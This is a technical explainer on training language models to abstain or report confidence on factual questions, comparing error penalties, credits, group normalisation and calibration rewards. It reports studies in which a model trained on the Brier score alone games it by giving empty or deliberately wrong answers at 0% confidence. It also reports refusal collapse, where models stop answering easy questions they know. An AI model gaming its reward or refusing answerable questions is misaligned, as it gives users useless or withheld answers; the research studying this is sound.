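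A deduction for errors can fail to discourage guessing if abstaining scores as low as a wrong answer. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, used PPO to train the open model Llama 2 7B under two rewards. Both gave +2 for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one, but abstaining scored −3 under the first and 0 under the second. As questions became less familiar, the model trained with the first reward increasingly guessed at random, while the model trained with the second increasingly abstained. A random guess on a four-option question scores −1.75 on average, which is better than abstaining under the first reward but worse under the second.

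Converting penalties into credits removes the negative rewards but not the negative signal, because GRPO still pushes wrong dates down.

### Where the equivalence fails

An algorithm without a baseline multiplies each output's update by the raw reward. With rewards of 1, 0 and −1, it makes the right date more likely and the two wrong dates less likely, and the abstention produces no update. With rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, it makes both the right date and the abstention more likely, and the wrong dates produce no update. Over a very large number of fresh samples, the two updates would differ only in size, because adding a constant to every reward has no effect on average. A group of four is too small for the constant's effect to cancel out, and with a fixed set of old outputs it might not cancel out at all.

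A KL anchor causes a different problem if the algorithm doesn't use group normalisation, because dividing all the rewards by $1+\lambda$ makes them weaker relative to the anchor. We can use the formula for the best possible model to calculate the size of this effect for the question about the chemist. The starting model answers that question correctly 10% of the time, answers it wrongly 70% of the time and abstains 20% of the time.

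| Reward | Anchor strength $\beta$ | Right | Wrong | Abstains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 0 / −1 | 1 | 37% | 35% | 27% |
| 1 / 0.5 / 0 | 1 | 21% | 54% | 25% |
| 1 / 0 / −3 | 1 | 54% | 7% | 39% |
| 1 / 0.75 / 0 | 1 | 19% | 50% | 30% |
| 1 / 0.75 / 0 | 0.25 | 54% | 7% | 39% |

With the same anchor, a penalty of 3 reduces wrong dates to 7%, while the matching credit leaves them at 50%. The difference disappears if $\beta$ is also divided by $1+\lambda$. An experiment that compares penalties with credits at a single $\beta$, without group normalisation, may therefore be measuring the strength of the anchor.

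Rescaling also matters when a developer adds the factual reward to another reward, such as a style score. *MO-GRPO* shows that multiplying the two rewards by different numbers can change which of two outputs gets the higher advantage.

Group normalisation preserves the equivalence, but it can also remove the effect of the penalty's size. *ViRA* (2026) proves that when one output in a group of $N$ scores below the others, which all score the same, its advantage is $-\sqrt{N-1}$ however small the gap. So in a group of three abstentions and one error, the error's advantage is −1.73 whether it scores 0.01 points or nine points below an abstention. The size of $\lambda$ matters only in groups that contain a right answer, a wrong answer and an abstention. Groups of two can't contain all three, so a model trained on them has a threshold of 50% whatever the penalty.

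*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) dropped the division by the standard deviation for this reason, so that raising the credit to 0.85 would teach abstention. After training with an answer key as the verifier, one of its models answered 46% of questions correctly and 16% wrongly, and abstained on the other 38%.

Positive-only training never directly lowers an output's probability, so it can't use deductions, but it can use credits as weights on the training examples. Suppose a model is asked for thousands of obscure birthdays and treats all the questions alike. It answers 80% of the time, and one in eight of its answers is right. The developer discards the errors and fine-tunes on the right answers with a weight of 1 and on the abstentions with a weight of 0.5. Right answers make up 10% of the original outputs and abstentions 20%, so after weighting the two count equally. A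 model that reproduces this mixture will answer only half of the next batch. If one in eight of its answers is still right, another round will reduce the share it answers to 20%.

In general, each round multiplies the odds of answering by the chance of being right divided by the credit for abstaining. The model answers more often only where that chance exceeds the credit, which is the same threshold as before, even though the model never trains on a wrong answer. Without the credit, the model would stop abstaining after one round. The calculation is idealised because it assumes the model already abstains sometimes and learns a general habit from the data as well as individual dates.

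### Teaching restraint by example

*R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early method of this kind. The model first answers every training question once. If its answer matches the reference, the question goes into a "certain" set, and otherwise into an "uncertain" set. The main version keeps the correct answer in both sets and adds "I am sure" or "I am unsure" after it. Another version replaces the answers in the uncertain set with phrases such as "It is impossible to know". Ordinary fine-tuning follows. The model's wrong answers determine which set a question belongs to, but they never appear in the training text.

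Zhang and colleagues tested the replacement version with LLaMA-7B on ParaRel, a set of questions about facts such as a person's citizenship. The model answered 44% of the questions and got 86% of those right. Over all the questions, it got 38% right and 6% wrong, and abstained on 56%. The same model fine-tuned on every correct answer got 64% right and 36% wrong. R-Tuning prevented most of these errors but lost the whole gain in right answers from ordinary fine-tuning, since the model already got 38% right before any fine-tuning. R-Tuning scores higher only if the penalty for an error is more than about 0.86 points. On the multiple-choice test MMLU, the R-Tuning model answered fewer than one question in ten.

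Wei and colleagues adapted rejection sampling fine-tuning in a similar way. The model writes several chains of reasoning for each question. They keep a chain that ends in "I don't know" if none of the model's 256 sampled answers was right, and one that ends in the correct answer otherwise.

The rule for sorting questions into known and unknown implicitly sets a threshold for answering. Kang and colleagues, who also fine-tuned models on abstentions, sampled 12 answers to each question and called it unfamiliar if more than six were wrong. Keeping the answer when at least half the samples are right corresponds to a penalty of $\lambda = 1$. Wei and colleagues keep it if the model is right once in 256 tries, which corresponds to a penalty of about 0.004. A model guessing birthdays at random would be right at least once in 256 tries about half the time, so about half of the birthdays it knew nothing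 about would enter the training set as known.

Kang and colleagues provide the best evidence that such examples can work. They proposed that a fine-tuned model answers unfamiliar questions with the kind of response that its training data paired with unfamiliar questions. To test this on MMLU, they relabelled half of the unfamiliar training questions as B and half as C, regardless of the true answers. The model's predictions still favoured the right letter on familiar test questions, but moved towards an even split between B and C on unfamiliar ones.

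They then trained Llama 2 7B on three versions of TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. When every question had its correct answer, the model made more errors as questions became less familiar. When "I don't know" replaced the answers to unfamiliar questions, the model instead abstained more often as questions became less familiar. When the same number of "I don't know" labels were placed at random, it abstained about equally often on familiar and unfamiliar questions. The labels therefore teach a model to abstain selectively only if they are attached to questions whose answers it doesn't know.

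This partly answers Schulman's argument against imitation, because a developer can estimate which facts a network holds by sampling from it.

Long answers are harder, because a training example has to leave out the unfamiliar parts of a biography and keep the rest. Kang and colleagues thought such examples would be expensive to collect and returned to reinforcement learning, with +2 for each correct fact and −3 for each incorrect one. They trained reward models to predict these scores, and found that on unfamiliar topics the predictions also followed the unfamiliar examples in the training data. A reward model trained on GPT-3.5's outputs gave far too much credit on obscure topics, while one trained on Llama 2's own outputs, which were mostly wrong on such topics, avoided this. In biographies, 64% of the facts were true with the reward model trained on Llama 2's outputs, against 53% with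 the one trained on GPT-3.5's and 47% after fine-tuning alone. For summaries of film and book plots, the shares were 80%, 54% and 45%. These gains support careful choice of training data, but they came from a reward that penalised errors.

### Correct facts that the model doesn't know

The main objection to rewarding correct content is that a correct answer can be a bad training example. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), using Google's PaLM 2-S model and questions about facts from Wikidata. They counted a fact as unknown if the model never produced it in 170 attempts with varied prompts. They then fine-tuned the model on equal-sized sets with different shares of known and unknown facts, and tested it on other questions.

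The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, and the unknown facts did harm only as the model learned them. After training on unknown facts alone, its test accuracy was 37.5% if training stopped at the best point and 25.8% if it continued for 50 passes through the data. Between those two points, accuracy on the facts that the original model had known best fell from 96% to 56%. In a linear fit that closely matched the results across all the training sets, learning a full set of known facts raised test accuracy by about 7 points, and learning a full set of unknown facts lowered it by about 8.

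Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know", in a training set where half the facts were unknown. The table shows their results, converted into shares of all test questions.

| Label for unknown facts | Length of training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Best stopping point | 43% | 57% | 0% |
| Correct answer | 50 passes | 39% | 61% | 0% |
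| "I don't know" | Best stopping point | 36% | 22% | 41% |
| "I don't know" | 50 passes | 34% | 21% | 44% |

Relabelling cut errors by more than half and largely prevented the damage from long training, but it lowered the share of right answers by about seven points at the best stopping point. Removing the unknown facts from the training set also prevented most of the damage. The objection therefore applies to rewarding correct facts indiscriminately, and positive-only training has remedies for it.

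Later work has clarified the cause. According to *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), earlier research had found that a model which learns new facts becomes more likely to produce the new answers even in unrelated contexts. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated the 2024 experiment with newer open models and again found a loss, this time of about 15 points on facts the models had known well. They then taught a model up to a million invented facts about where places are. Its accuracy on real places fell by up to 39 points when the invented places had plausible names such as "Bergadena", but by at most 4 when the names were random codes.

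If the model had just learned to answer regardless of what it knows, both kinds of name should have done similar harm. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts mainly interfere with stored facts about similar things. Their remedy, which resembles a KL anchor, adds a term that keeps the model's predictions close to those of an earlier copy of itself. This reduced the loss from 15 points to 2, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts. But they count a wrong answer as an error only if the model used to get the question right. Schulman was worried about questions that a model could never answer, and these experiments don't measure how often it guesses at those.

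Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, tried matching whole training answers to what a model knows. Their method, Recall Rewrite, splits each training answer into claims and writes five questions about each factual claim. The model answers each question twice. Another model then rewrites the training answer to remove any claims the first model doesn't recall consistently, or turns the answer into a refusal if too little remains. They fine-tuned Qwen 3 4B on about 3,500 examples and asked it for biographies of 500 people. The table compares Recall Rewrite with three alternatives. The numbers of unsupported claims are approximate and calculated from the other columns.

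| Training answers | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Factual precision | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5,061 | 9,000 | 36% | 4 |
| Written by the model itself (FLAME) | 5,066 | 9,800 | 34% | 6 |
| Without claims the model finds improbable (UNIT-cut) | 5,043 | 6,100 | 45% | 3 |
| Without claims it can't recall (Recall Rewrite) | 2,561 | 2,000 | 56% | 252 |

The most encouraging result for positive-only training comes from UNIT-cut, which removed about a third of the unsupported claims and almost none of the supported ones. Recall Rewrite removed over three-quarters of the unsupported claims, but it also halved the number of supported ones and refused half of the requests. Some of its refusals were unrelated to missing knowledge. On an instruction-following test, it refused 30 of 541 prompts, and most of those 30 were for creative writing. Training on the model's own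 unchecked answers didn't help, because it repeats any mistakes in them.

Becker and colleagues also varied the share of known claims while keeping 302 refusals in the training set. When all the factual claims in the remaining answers were known, the model refused 214 of the 500 biographies. When half were unknown, it refused 13, and precision fell from 52% to 40%. This fits the result with randomly placed abstentions, because the model can't learn when to refuse from examples that also answer questions beyond its knowledge.

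A dataset matched to a model's knowledge before training can quickly go out of date, at least in mathematics. In *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), a small model that got 70% of school maths problems right trained with a penalty of about 2.9 for errors, which made answering worthwhile only above 75% accuracy. A developer who sorted the problems beforehand would have labelled many of them "I don't know". Within 40 steps of reinforcement learning, the model's accuracy had passed 75%, and it went on answering 94% of the problems. Obscure birthdays leave less room for improvement, since practice can't supply a date the model never learned. But where training does make a model more accurate, a developer has to sample from it again and rebuild the dataset, or the model will learn from the old labels to decline questions it can now answer.

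## The case for training stated confidence and applying the penalty at use

A developer can also leave the choice to abstain out of training. The model answers every question and gives a probability that its answer is right, and a separate rule determines whether the user sees the answer. The model might answer the question about the chemist with 12 March and a confidence of 30%. A quiz app that shows any answer above 20% would display the date, while an archive that requires 90% would display "I don't know". The penalty for an error now sets the threshold in that rule, at $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$ as before, and the developer can change the threshold without retraining the model.

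The main argument for this design is that penalising errors in training can make a model abstain on almost everything, including questions it can answer. *Abstention as an Action* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) explains how this refusal collapse can happen and reproduces it in language models.

### Why a penalised model can stop answering

Each output can be treated as two decisions, whether to answer and what answer to give. The model answers with probability $a = \sigma(v)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $v$ is a number that training adjusts. A small change in $v$ changes $a$ by about $a(1-a)$ times as much. This factor is largest, at 0.25, when the model answers half the time, and it shrinks towards zero as the model comes to answer always or never.

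Answering is worth $m = q - \lambda(1-q)$ points on average, where $q$ is the chance of being right. The reward therefore pushes $v$ with a strength of

$$a(1-a)\,m$$

and the KL anchor pulls it back towards its starting value $v_0$ with a strength of

$$\beta\, a(1-a)\,(v_0 - v)$$

Both contain the factor $a(1-a)$, so both shrink toward zero as the model stops answering. The table shows this for the question about the chemist, with $\lambda = 3$ and $\beta = 0.04$. The model initially answers 80% of the time, and each answer loses 2.5 points on average.

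| Probability of answering | $a(1-a)$ | Push from the reward | Pull from the anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.16 | −0.40 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.09 | −0.23 | +0.013 |
| 1% | 0.0099 | −0.025 | +0.0024 |
| 0.1% | 0.0010 | −0.0025 | +0.0003 |

The anchor becomes slightly stronger relative to the reward as the model drifts, but by then neither has much effect. It also does little to discourage total silence. Never answering this question would incur a KL penalty of about 0.06 points, whereas the starting model loses 2 points on it on average. A divergence measured in the other direction, averaged over the starting model's outputs, would penalise the model increasingly as answers disappeared, but developers don't usually use it.

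Abstaining is the right outcome for this question. But if the decision to answer depends on something that all questions share, lowering $v$ for obscure birthdays also lowers it for famous ones. Suppose the model has a 95% chance of getting a famous birthday right, so answering is worth 0.8 points. Once its probability of answering has fallen to 0.1%, the reward pushes it back up with a strength of only 0.0008.

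In the models that Che and colleagues analyse mathematically, collapse requires three conditions, and removing any one of them prevents it:

- Answering every question would lose points on average, because the model's average chance of being right is below the answer threshold.
- The model decides whether to answer from a shared signal with a limited range, so what it learns on hard questions spreads to easy ones.
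- Abstaining is an action that the model can choose during training.

The first condition depends on the training questions as well as the penalty. A model that gets 70% of its questions right meets it when $\lambda = 9$ but not when $\lambda = 1$. The second condition explains why the exam argument doesn't predict the collapse. If every question had its own $v$, and the anchor were weak, the model would learn to answer the questions above the threshold and decline the rest. With a shared signal, the model has to amplify the signal a great deal before the easy questions stand out again, which takes a very long time when there are almost no answers to learn from.

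A developer who watches only the average reward could easily mistake the collapse for progress. The average starts out negative, when the model answers everything, and rises to zero as the model stops answering.

### How group normalisation erases the penalty

GRPO can also change which questions the model learns to answer. Suppose the model has nearly stopped answering, and a group of eight outputs contains seven abstentions and one error. By the *ViRA* result in the previous section, the error's advantage is $-\sqrt{7}$, whatever $\lambda$ is. A correct answer in its place would have an advantage of $+\sqrt{7}$. If the model's answer is correct with probability $q$, its average advantage is proportional to $2q-1$, which is positive when $q$ is above one half. The answer threshold therefore moves to 50%, even if the designer chose a penalty of 9.

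For example, with $\lambda = 4.5$, a model should answer only when it is at least 82% likely to be right. An answer with a 70% chance of being right loses 0.65 points on average, yet the normalised update makes such answers more likely while they are rare. Once groups contain several answers, the size of the penalty matters again and the update makes these answers less likely. Che and colleagues show that the model can settle at an intermediate answer rate that depends on group size rather than the penalty.

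Groups that lose the penalty seem to be common in practice. He et al. trained with groups of eight and a penalty that varied between questions, and found that most groups contained only one or two distinct rewards. Groups with a right answer, an error and an abstention were rare and became rarer during training. Doubling the group size to 16 didn't make the model respond to the penalty.

Some training systems discard groups in which every output has the same reward and sample new ones. According to Che and colleagues, this doesn't prevent collapse, because each update then moves the model further but needs more sampled outputs, and the two effects cancel. Dropping the division by the standard deviation restores the intended threshold but leaves the factor $a(1-a)$ in place, so a model can still collapse.

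### Collapse in language models

Che and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, using short trivia questions and a penalty of 4.5. Four-fifths of the training questions were hard (the model got them right 15% to 35% of the time) and the rest were easy (at least 90%). They restricted the first position of each output to a choice between answering and refusing, so they could directly read the probability of answering. They left out group normalisation, so normalisation erasing the penalty can't explain the result.

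The researchers then tracked 500 easy questions that they had kept out of training. In all three runs, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten updates, and to at most 0.00002 by the end of training at 8,000 updates. When forced to answer, the model still got 94% to 97% right, so it had stopped answering even though it still had the knowledge.

In each of three pairs of runs, the control used the same questions and anchor but removed the reward signal from the hard questions. Its median probability of answering the easy questions stayed at 1.000 at every check. This is good evidence that penalties on hard questions had spread to easy ones. At the end of the collapsed runs, the reward gradient was 0 and the anchor's gradient was below $2 \times 10^{-10}$, while the reward gradient in a control run at the same point was 108.

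A single run with the larger Qwen2.5-7B also collapsed within ten updates, although this model began more cautiously, answering only about half of the questions it could. Its median probability of answering stayed near 0.0001 for roughly 6,000 updates, then returned to 1.0 before update 8,000. The average recovered only to 0.65, so the model still declined many easy questions. The late recovery fits the theory, which predicts a long plateau that the model can eventually leave. A developer would have to keep training for thousands of updates, while the model answered almost nothing, to see it recover.

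The maths experiments in *Honesty Is a Race* partly test this. With a penalty of about 9, a model that started at 70% accuracy ended up answering at most 3% of problems in both runs. With the previous section's penalty of about 2.9, the same model kept answering, because practice raised its accuracy past the threshold in time. So a penalty that initially makes answering score worse on average than abstaining doesn't always lead the model to almost stop answering.

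TruthRL, the method of Wei and colleagues, seems to be a counterexample, since it reduced errors with $\lambda = 1$ and didn't collapse. Che and colleagues reply that its threshold is already 50%, so normalisation doesn't change it. They add that its training questions, some of which came with retrieved text, may have been easy enough that answering earned more reward on average than abstaining. This is plausible, but they inferred it rather than measuring it on TruthRL's data.

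Their own tests are also narrow, covering only one model family and short questions. The researchers chose the mix of questions so that answering everything would lose points. Forcing the choice at the first position makes abstaining much simpler than it is for a model that reasons for a page before declining. The experiments show that a harsh penalty on mostly hard questions can very quickly stop a model from answering, but not how often this happens in ordinary training.

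Other researchers still reward abstention but try to prevent the collapse by adjusting the reward during training. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which trains search agents, bases the reward for abstaining on the model's estimated chance of getting each question right. It then lowers that reward when the model abstains too often and raises it when the model abstains too rarely.

*Honesty Is a Race* suggests starting with a mild penalty and making it harsher once the model's accuracy exceeds the stricter threshold. The paper tested this on logic puzzles in which an unproved claim earned a guaranteed payoff, as "I don't know" does here. A model that started on generous terms gave the honest verdict on at least 67% of the relevant puzzles throughout its later training on stricter terms. The same model trained on the stricter terms from the beginning fell to between 4% and 15% before partly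 recovering. The schedule relies on accuracy improving with practice, so it may do little for facts such as obscure birthdays.

### Scoring the confidence instead

Che and colleagues' own remedy is to remove the third condition. The model must answer every question and report a confidence $c$, and training scores the report. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A confidence of 80% costs 0.04 if the answer is right and 0.64 if it is wrong. If the true chance of being right is $q$, the average cost is

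$$q(1-c)^2 + (1-q)c^2 = (c-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The last term doesn't depend on $c$, so the model does best by reporting $c = q$. Statisticians call such a scoring rule proper.

The Brier score pushes the reported confidence with a strength of $2(q-c)$, which doesn't fade as the confidence approaches zero. If the model reports 0% on a question that it would get right 95% of the time, the push is 1.9, close to the largest possible. Every output also contains an answer that the verifier can check, so the model never stops receiving information about which questions it can answer. (If the model writes its confidence as an ordinary piece of text, a vanishing factor can return at the extremes. Che and colleagues expect little harm from this, because models usually start out overconfident.)

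The Brier score has a serious flaw when used alone, because a model can improve its score by giving worse answers. If the model has a 12.5% chance of getting the chemist's birthday right and reports exactly that, its average Brier score is 0.109, where lower is better. If it answers "31 February" with 0% confidence, it is certain to be wrong and scores zero. The same incentive exists on any question the model gets right less than half the time, since $q(1-q)$ shrinks as $q$ falls from one half to zero.

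The remedy is to reward correct answers. With a reward of one point, the honest attempt earns an average of 0.125 − 0.109, or 0.016 points, barely more than the zero for "31 February". A two-point reward raises that average to 0.141. Che and colleagues therefore recommend more than one point, and used two.

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) observed the flaw in a real model. They took a model they had already trained to answer questions and trained it further on the Brier score alone. Its accuracy fell to zero because it learned to give empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence.

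The developer also has to keep the threshold out of the training score. In a simulation, Che and colleagues stopped scoring differences in confidence below a threshold of 75%. The learned confidence got stuck at 74.99% because lowering it further didn't change the score. The resulting decisions about when to answer were often worse than with the full score and never better.

### How well trained confidence works

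Che and colleagues got much better results by scoring confidence on the mixture of questions that had led the 1.5B model to stop answering. The share of easy questions on which the model's confidence cleared the 82% threshold rose from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69% in the same runs. At the end of a single run of the 7B model, confidence was above the threshold on 98% of easy questions and accuracy was 94%.

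These confidences came from a small linear component trained to read them off the model's internal state, not from the model's own words, so the experiments leave open whether a model can learn to state its confidence in words. The component was the weak point. At first it rated the model confident enough to answer fewer than half of the easy questions, even though the model got more than 90% of them right.

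Damani and colleagues tested a method called RLCR, in which the model writes out its reasoning, gives an answer, analyses its own uncertainty and states a confidence between 0 and 1. The reward is 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier score of the stated confidence. They prove that a model maximises this reward by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating that answer's true chance of being right.

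They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, each of which requires combining facts from two paragraphs. Each question came with several paragraphs, but for two-thirds of the questions the researchers had removed one or both of the two needed. They then tested the model on HotpotQA and on six other question sets covering trivia, science, common sense and maths. Calibration error in the table is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that were right.

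| Training reward | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on other sets | Calibration error on other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| 1 / 0.5 / 0, with abstention | 62.1% | 0.31 | 54% | 0.35 |
| Brier score only | 0% | 0.00 | 0% | 0.00 |
| Correctness and Brier score (RLCR) | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

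On HotpotQA, RLCR kept almost all the accuracy of ordinary training and nearly eliminated the calibration error. The model trained for correctness alone gave a confidence above 90% almost every time. The row for training on the Brier score alone shows that a useless model can look perfect on calibration error, as it can on accuracy on attempted questions.

The comparison with abstention training measures calibration, but it doesn't establish which method would leave fewer errors for the same number of correct answers. Damani and colleagues told the abstention-trained model never to abstain during the test and asked it to state its confidence, which it had never learned to do. They also suggest that rewarding abstention can discourage a model from attempting hard questions and learning from them. On HotpotQA, though, the abstention-trained model was exactly as accurate as the RLCR model when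 it had to answer.

The gains carried over only partly to other questions. A calibration error of 0.21 means the stated confidence was off by about 21 points on average, enough to put many answers on the wrong side of a threshold. Damani and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and note that the model could state high confidence in contradictory answers to the same question. The method also worked on a second model family, OLMo-2, where it cut the HotpotQA calibration error from 0.38 to 0.09. With the newer Qwen3-8B, the error fell only from 0.36 to 0.23.

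RLCR still penalises errors during training. A right answer given with confidence $c$ earns $2c - c^2$, and a wrong one loses $c^2$. At full confidence the rewards are +1 and −1, the same as in the three-outcome reward with $\lambda = 1$, and at zero confidence both are 0, the same as for an abstention.

He and colleagues prove a more general connection. Suppose a rule shows only answers whose confidence is at least $t$. A correct answer it shows earns $1-t$ points, an error it shows loses $t$, and a hidden answer scores zero. The RLCR reward is twice the average of this score over all thresholds from 0 to 1. Training stated confidence therefore penalises errors at every threshold at once, so someone can choose a particular threshold later.

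### Putting the threshold in the prompt

The method He and colleagues propose, RLEC, is a compromise. It keeps abstention as an action but states the threshold in each training prompt, as Kalai and colleagues proposed for tests, so that one model can learn to be more or less cautious on request. Wu and colleagues had tried this earlier, but error rates hardly changed when the threshold did. He and colleagues reproduced the failure and traced it to group normalisation. When they added normalisation to RLEC, it also stopped responding to the threshold.

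Without normalisation, a few prompts with high thresholds can dominate an update, because the penalty of $t/(1-t)$ reaches 99 points at a threshold of 99%. He and colleagues therefore multiplied every reward by $(1-t)^b$ and raised $b$ gradually from 0 to 1 during training. By the end, a right answer earns $1-t$ and an error loses $t$. This scaling does not change the answer threshold, because all the rewards for a given prompt shrink by the same factor.

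Qwen3-4B-Base was trained on maths problems and HotpotQA and tested on eight benchmarks. Raising the threshold in the prompt from 10% to 90% increased abstentions from about 19% to 49%. Accuracy on attempted questions rose from about 68% to 81%, still well short of the 90% requested.

The model also didn't collapse, even though it could abstain throughout training. This is consistent with Che and colleagues' theory, since many of the training prompts set low thresholds, at which answering usually scores better than abstaining. But it suggests that a developer may be able to avoid collapse without removing abstention from training.

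RLEC and RLCR performed about equally well overall. He and colleagues scored both with the rule above, averaging over thresholds from 0 to 90% and giving each benchmark equal weight. RLCR scored higher with the 4B model (0.173 to 0.153), and RLEC scored higher with a 30B model (0.188 to 0.146). The researchers trained each model only once per setting, so differences of this size could be partly chance. Their RLCR model stated confidences only in steps of a tenth, so requiring 85% confidence would have the same effect as requiring 90%. RLEC responded to much smaller changes in the threshold.

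Both methods did worst on obscure facts, the questions in these tests most like the chemist's birthday. The 30B model could answer only about 8% of the questions in SimpleQA-Verified, a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA. With either method, its accuracy on the questions it attempted was on average about 37 points below the requested level. The gap was almost the same after ordinary training for correctness. RLEC scored −0.13 on these questions and RLCR scored −0.31, while a model that always abstained would have scored 0.

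## What a model learns from its wrong answers that its right answers do not teach

When a model that knows nothing about a chemist guesses their birthday, confirmation that the guess is right carries about 8.5 bits of information. A rejection carries about 0.004 bits, because it rules out one date in 365. Learning that an answer is wrong can therefore lead a model to the right one only if the model already partly knows it or there are few alternatives.

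### What one update does to the other dates

A language model gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a score. It turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and rescaling the results to sum to one. To keep the arithmetic simple, treat each date, and "I don't know", as a single token. Zhu and colleagues derive what an update does to the scores. If the update rewards an answer $y$, then, up to a factor common to all the answers,

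$$\Delta z_y = +\eta\,(1-\pi_y), \qquad \Delta z_v = -\eta\,\pi_v \ \text{ for every other answer } v$$

where $z$ is a score, $\pi$ a probability and $\eta$ the step size. If the update penalises $y$, both signs flip. So a reward raises one score and lowers all the others, while a penalty lowers one score and raises all the others, with the largest rises going to the answers the model already favoured.

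Suppose the model's 70% probability of giving a wrong date consists of 30% on 3 July, 20% on 9 November and 20% spread over the other 362 dates. The table shows one step of each kind with $\eta = 1$, a far larger step size than real training uses.

| Answer | Before | After rewarding "12 March" | After penalising "3 July" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "12 March" (right) | 10% | 24.7% | 11.7% |
| "3 July" | 30% | 22.3% | 15.7% |
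| "9 November" | 20% | 16.4% | 25.8% |
| The other 362 dates together | 20% | 20.1% | 21.1% |
| "I don't know" | 20% | 16.4% | 25.8% |

The reward more than doubles the probability of the right date, and some of that gain comes from "I don't know". The penalty halves the probability of 3 July, which frees 14 percentage points. Less than 2 of those points go to the right date, about 6 go to "I don't know", and about 7 go to other wrong dates.

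"I don't know" gains a large share of the freed probability here only because the model already abstains a fifth of the time. If it abstained 1% of the time and the other 19 percentage points were spread over the 362 dates, the same penalty would move 83% of the freed probability to other wrong dates and less than 1% to "I don't know". On a true-or-false question, all of it would go to the right answer.

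Repeating the penalty helps, because 9 November will also be penalised when the model samples it. Averaged over very many samples, training only on wrong answers moves probability from errors to both the right date and "I don't know", and whichever of the two starts out more probable increases its lead. In the table, that is "I don't know". A two-outcome reward would penalise "I don't know" as well, so only the right date could gain, but training rarely repeats one question often enough to penalise hundreds of wrong dates.

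Because of the factor $1-\pi_y$, a penalty has less effect the more probable the wrong answer is. If the model gave 3 July 99% of the time, each penalty would move its score only a seventieth as far as in the table. Zhu and colleagues count this as a strength because it protects the ordinary words and grammar that wrong answers share with right ones. For facts it is also a weakness, because the most probable errors are the hardest to correct.

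Penalising an answer that the model rarely gives can make the right answer less likely. Suppose 3 July, a wrong date, has 70%, while 12 March (the right date), 9 November and "I don't know" have 5% each. One penalty on 9 November raises 3 July to 84% and lowers 12 March to 3%, because nearly all the benefit goes to the most likely wrong answer. Models seldom sample their unlikely answers, so this is mostly a danger when the wrong answers come from another source. The danger also applies to older methods such as unlikelihood training, introduced in 2019, which added a term to ordinary training to lower the probability of unwanted words, such as repetitions.

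### Training on one half of the evidence

The cleanest experiments on wrong answers come from mathematics. Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 problems. The model attempted each problem eight times, and they updated it on only the right attempts, only the wrong attempts, or both. They measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts is right. The table shows the percentages for the MATH test set and for AIME 2025, a much harder competition.

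| Updates on | MATH pass@1 | MATH pass@256 | AIME pass@1 | AIME pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (starting model) | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Right attempts only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong attempts only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| Both (GRPO) | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Both, right attempts at a tenth of the weight | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

Wrong attempts alone brought almost the whole gain on the first try, although no update ever directly rewarded a right answer. Right attempts alone did nearly as well on the first try but cost the model variety. After 256 tries it solved fewer MATH problems than before training, so it had largely lost some solutions that it used to find occasionally. (The AIME differences at 256 tries are less impressive than they look, since the competition has only 30 problems and ten percentage points is three of them.)

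In the same paper, Qwen3-4B scored 94.5% on MATH in its reasoning mode, where it reasons at length before answering. With that mode switched off, wrong-only training raised its score to 94.0%, while right-only training brought no improvement. This helps explain why penalties worked, since the model already had the ability and suppressing bad attempts was enough to bring it out.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, tested what happens when a model lacks the ability. They repeated the comparison with Qwen2.5-7B, which is strong at maths, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is weaker, and added SynLogic, a set of logic puzzles that neither model could do. The table shows accuracy in per cent, and "Both" refers to DAPO, a variant of GRPO.

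| Updates on | Qwen, maths | Qwen, puzzles | Llama, maths | Llama, puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.8 | 1.5 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| Right attempts only | 70.3 | 24.8 | 35.7 | 13.0 |
| Wrong attempts only | 68.7 | 1.5 | 36.9 | 0.0 |
| Both | 71.0 | 42.6 | 38.6 | 21.0 |

On the puzzles, the model learned nothing from wrong attempts alone. This is consistent with the token arithmetic, since a penalty shifts probability to whatever the model already considers likely, and almost none of that was useful here. But adding wrong attempts to right ones raised Qwen's score from 25% to 43%, because the right attempts had made useful answers likely enough for the penalties to shift probability to them.

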